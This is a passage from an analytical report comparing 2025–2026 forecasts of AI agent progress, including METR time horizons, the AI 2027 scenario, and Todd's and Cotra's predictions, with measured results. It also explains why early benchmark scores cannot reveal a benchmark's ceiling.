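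The sample was far from typical. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave later dates scored slightly higher on their benchmark forecasts, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### One scenario, several possible grades

The AI Futures Project also measured how fast its predicted quantities changed compared with the scenario, where 1 means the same speed and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging by category gave an overall figure of about 0.65. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than what models can do.

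The time-horizon forecast behind *AI 2027* was harder to grade because the group had published the wrong curve by mistake. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the forecasting model, which would put progress on schedule. But it grew only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which would put progress well behind.

That typical run puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks at the end of 2026. METR's November results make this look too high. If recent models succeed about half the time on week-long tasks, their 80% horizon must be shorter than a week.

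The scenario looks much less accurate when compared with records of real work. Naam estimates that it overstated the length of tasks that agents handle inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. That is nearly seven doublings, or about two years of progress at METR's latest pace. Part of the gap arises because requests are vague and staff already know the code, so the gap partly reflects disagreement about what the forecast was meant to measure.

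### Todd's review

In October 2026 Todd, who founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, when they said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

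Most of the examples aren't agentic:

| Measure | Forecast | Result | Agentic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% horizon | most expected 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 | yes |
| FrontierMath (hard math questions) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | no |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | no |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | most expected 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% | no |
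| OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | no |
| Solving a famous open math problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 | no |

The largest misses are in mathematics, so they aren't evidence of how well people forecast agents' progress. On the one clearly agentic measure, Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. The title's claim about "almost everyone" is therefore based mostly on other kinds of progress. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 missed in the opposite direction.

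In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours the following February, about six months later than those arguments suggested was possible.

Todd says the forecasts that were too low were so partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The horizon forecasts fit this explanation. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to about two hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months to nearly eight. The common forecast of three hours and Todd's forecast of six both fall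 between those figures.

The other reason is that Todd thought in percentage points. If progress is steadily exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This comparison works fairly well for low scores, because both rises roughly double the odds of success. It fails for higher scores, where a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by six.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

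On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of a result below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too low. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She didn't take that noisy estimate literally, but of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that would take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months left, she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

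Cotra's reason was partly that long tasks can be easier to divide than short ones. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people would be nearly impossible, because each action depends on the last, but a month-long software project divides more easily. If agents can do the pieces and keep good records, they might be able to complete projects of almost any length, and the horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

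The later results fall between her two forecasts. In its November update, METR put recent models at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is 1.7 times her January median and at the top of her January range. Her March figure is so far at least 2.5 times too high, so the January forecast, which she abandoned, has been closer. The comparison is loose because Kinniment and colleagues used longer and more open-ended tasks than she had in mind. Models released late in the year could also still raise the figure.

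Simply extrapolating METR's revised trend would have been more accurate than either. That trend doubled every 131 days, so a starting point of 12 hours in February gives about 36 hours in early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Cotra had also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, some of them agentic. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the status of each in August. She had given agents an 80% chance of playing Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, and Claude Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours of play. She had given the same chance to agents organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish. She could find no clear case of this, though every part seemed feasible. She had given a 20% chance to agents organizing a wedding with 100 guests, and nobody had reported one that could.

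Across all ten, Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress was ahead of schedule in games but only roughly on track in practical organizing. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Extending the seven-month trend

METR published its original trend in March 2025, so later models can test it. The newest model in the study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months, then m months after that release it should be

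- horizon = 59 minutes × 2^(m / 7)

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared about 11.5 months later. If the horizon doubled every 7 months, it would have grown by a factor of 2^(11.5/7), or 3.12, from 59 minutes to 184 minutes. METR estimated it at about 12 hours, almost four times as long as predicted.

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prediction | METR's estimate | Estimate ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
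| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1 h 42 min | 2 h 17 min | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2 h 24 min | 4 h 49 min | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5 | 2 h 31 min | about 6 h | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 3 h 4 min | about 12 h | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 | about 6 h | about 40 h, on new tasks | nearly 7 |

The GPT-5.2 estimate comes from Lee, who reports that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long.

The error grew steadily, as it would if the horizon was growing exponentially but faster than forecast. The horizon rose from 59 minutes to 12 hours in 11.5 months, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.2 months. METR's margin of error for its original trend is too small to explain the difference. Even at the fast end of that margin, a doubling every 166 days, Opus 4.6 would have reached 4 hours 14 minutes, below the 5.3-hour lower bound of its interval.

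On METR's original tasks, the old trend's predictions for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall within the models' 95% intervals, so the trend was still defensible in November 2025. On the revised tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), both predictions fall below the intervals, which start at 117 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 minutes for Opus 4.5. The forecast's failure therefore became clear only after METR changed the tasks, which also changed the estimated trend.

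### Predicting agents from other measures

Forecasters can also predict an agent's results from tests it has already taken. Naam did this by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into 80% horizons. Naam also describes a chart in which Todd used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. That estimate roughly agrees with METR's finding of about a week, though the two figures may be based on different success rates.

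General ability is a useful guide because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found, for example, that OSWorld scores correlate well with scores on programming tests. But models with the same general ability can still score quite differently on a single benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index in November 2026, yet in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup they scored 79% and 70.3%, respectively. Even with exact index scores, a forecaster who knew nothing else would have predicted the same result for both models and been at least four points off for one of them.

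Forecasts can instead start from effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, as the AI Futures Project's model does. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters now give more weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, than to time horizons. Uplift seems to follow effective compute more regularly than time horizons do, but it is harder to measure, so forecasts of it are harder to check.

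### Direction, shape and dates

Every forecaster in the first table correctly expected scores to rise, which was easy to predict because there was no serious case for a fall. The shape of the rise was also fairly predictable on the time-horizon scale, where growth stayed roughly exponential. Forecasters had much more trouble predicting its speed, and most of the large errors for 2026 came from assuming that the faster pace would not last.

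The survey's median forecast implies a reasonably accurate date for agents matching people on OSWorld, although respondents weren't asked for one. It had the success rate rising from 24.5% to 60% over 2025, which is a 4.6-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, agents would have reached the human score of 72.4% in about May 2026. They passed it between December 2025 and April 2026, depending on which runs count. *AI 2027* predicted they would be close to that level by mid-2025, which was too early.

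Forecasts of more distant events are much less stable. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for automating programming moved later over the course of 2025. Then, in three months, the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought one such date forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's revised tasks and results from three new models among the reasons. A change of more than a year after so little new data shows that the earlier forecast was imprecise.

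### Why early scores don't reveal the ceiling

The final ceiling is the hardest part to forecast, for a mathematical reason. Suppose that a score follows an S-curve with a ceiling M, a midpoint at month m and an early doubling time of d months:

- score at month t = M / (1 + 2^((m − t) / d))

Long before the midpoint, the power of 2 is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula becomes almost exactly

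- score ≈ M × 2^((t − m) / d)

Halving M and moving the midpoint d months earlier leaves this second formula unchanged. Early scores can therefore reveal the doubling time, but they can't separate a high ceiling with a late midpoint from a low ceiling with an early one. Two made-up benchmarks with a doubling time of four months show the problem:

| | Start | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
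|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 100%, midpoint at month 24 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 50% | 89% |
| Ceiling 50%, midpoint at month 20 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.6% | 10.0% | 33% | 47% |

After a year, the scores on the two curves are about one point apart. The standard error at that level is 1.7 points on a benchmark the size of OSWorld, so a forecaster couldn't tell which curve the results were following. Two years later, the score on one curve is almost twice the score on the other.

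Attempts to work out the highest possible score from the tasks themselves failed on SWE-bench Verified, even when scores were already high. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. Developers have since reported scores of about 95%, above both that figure and the 84% limit implied by OpenAI's audit, though leaked answers may have helped.
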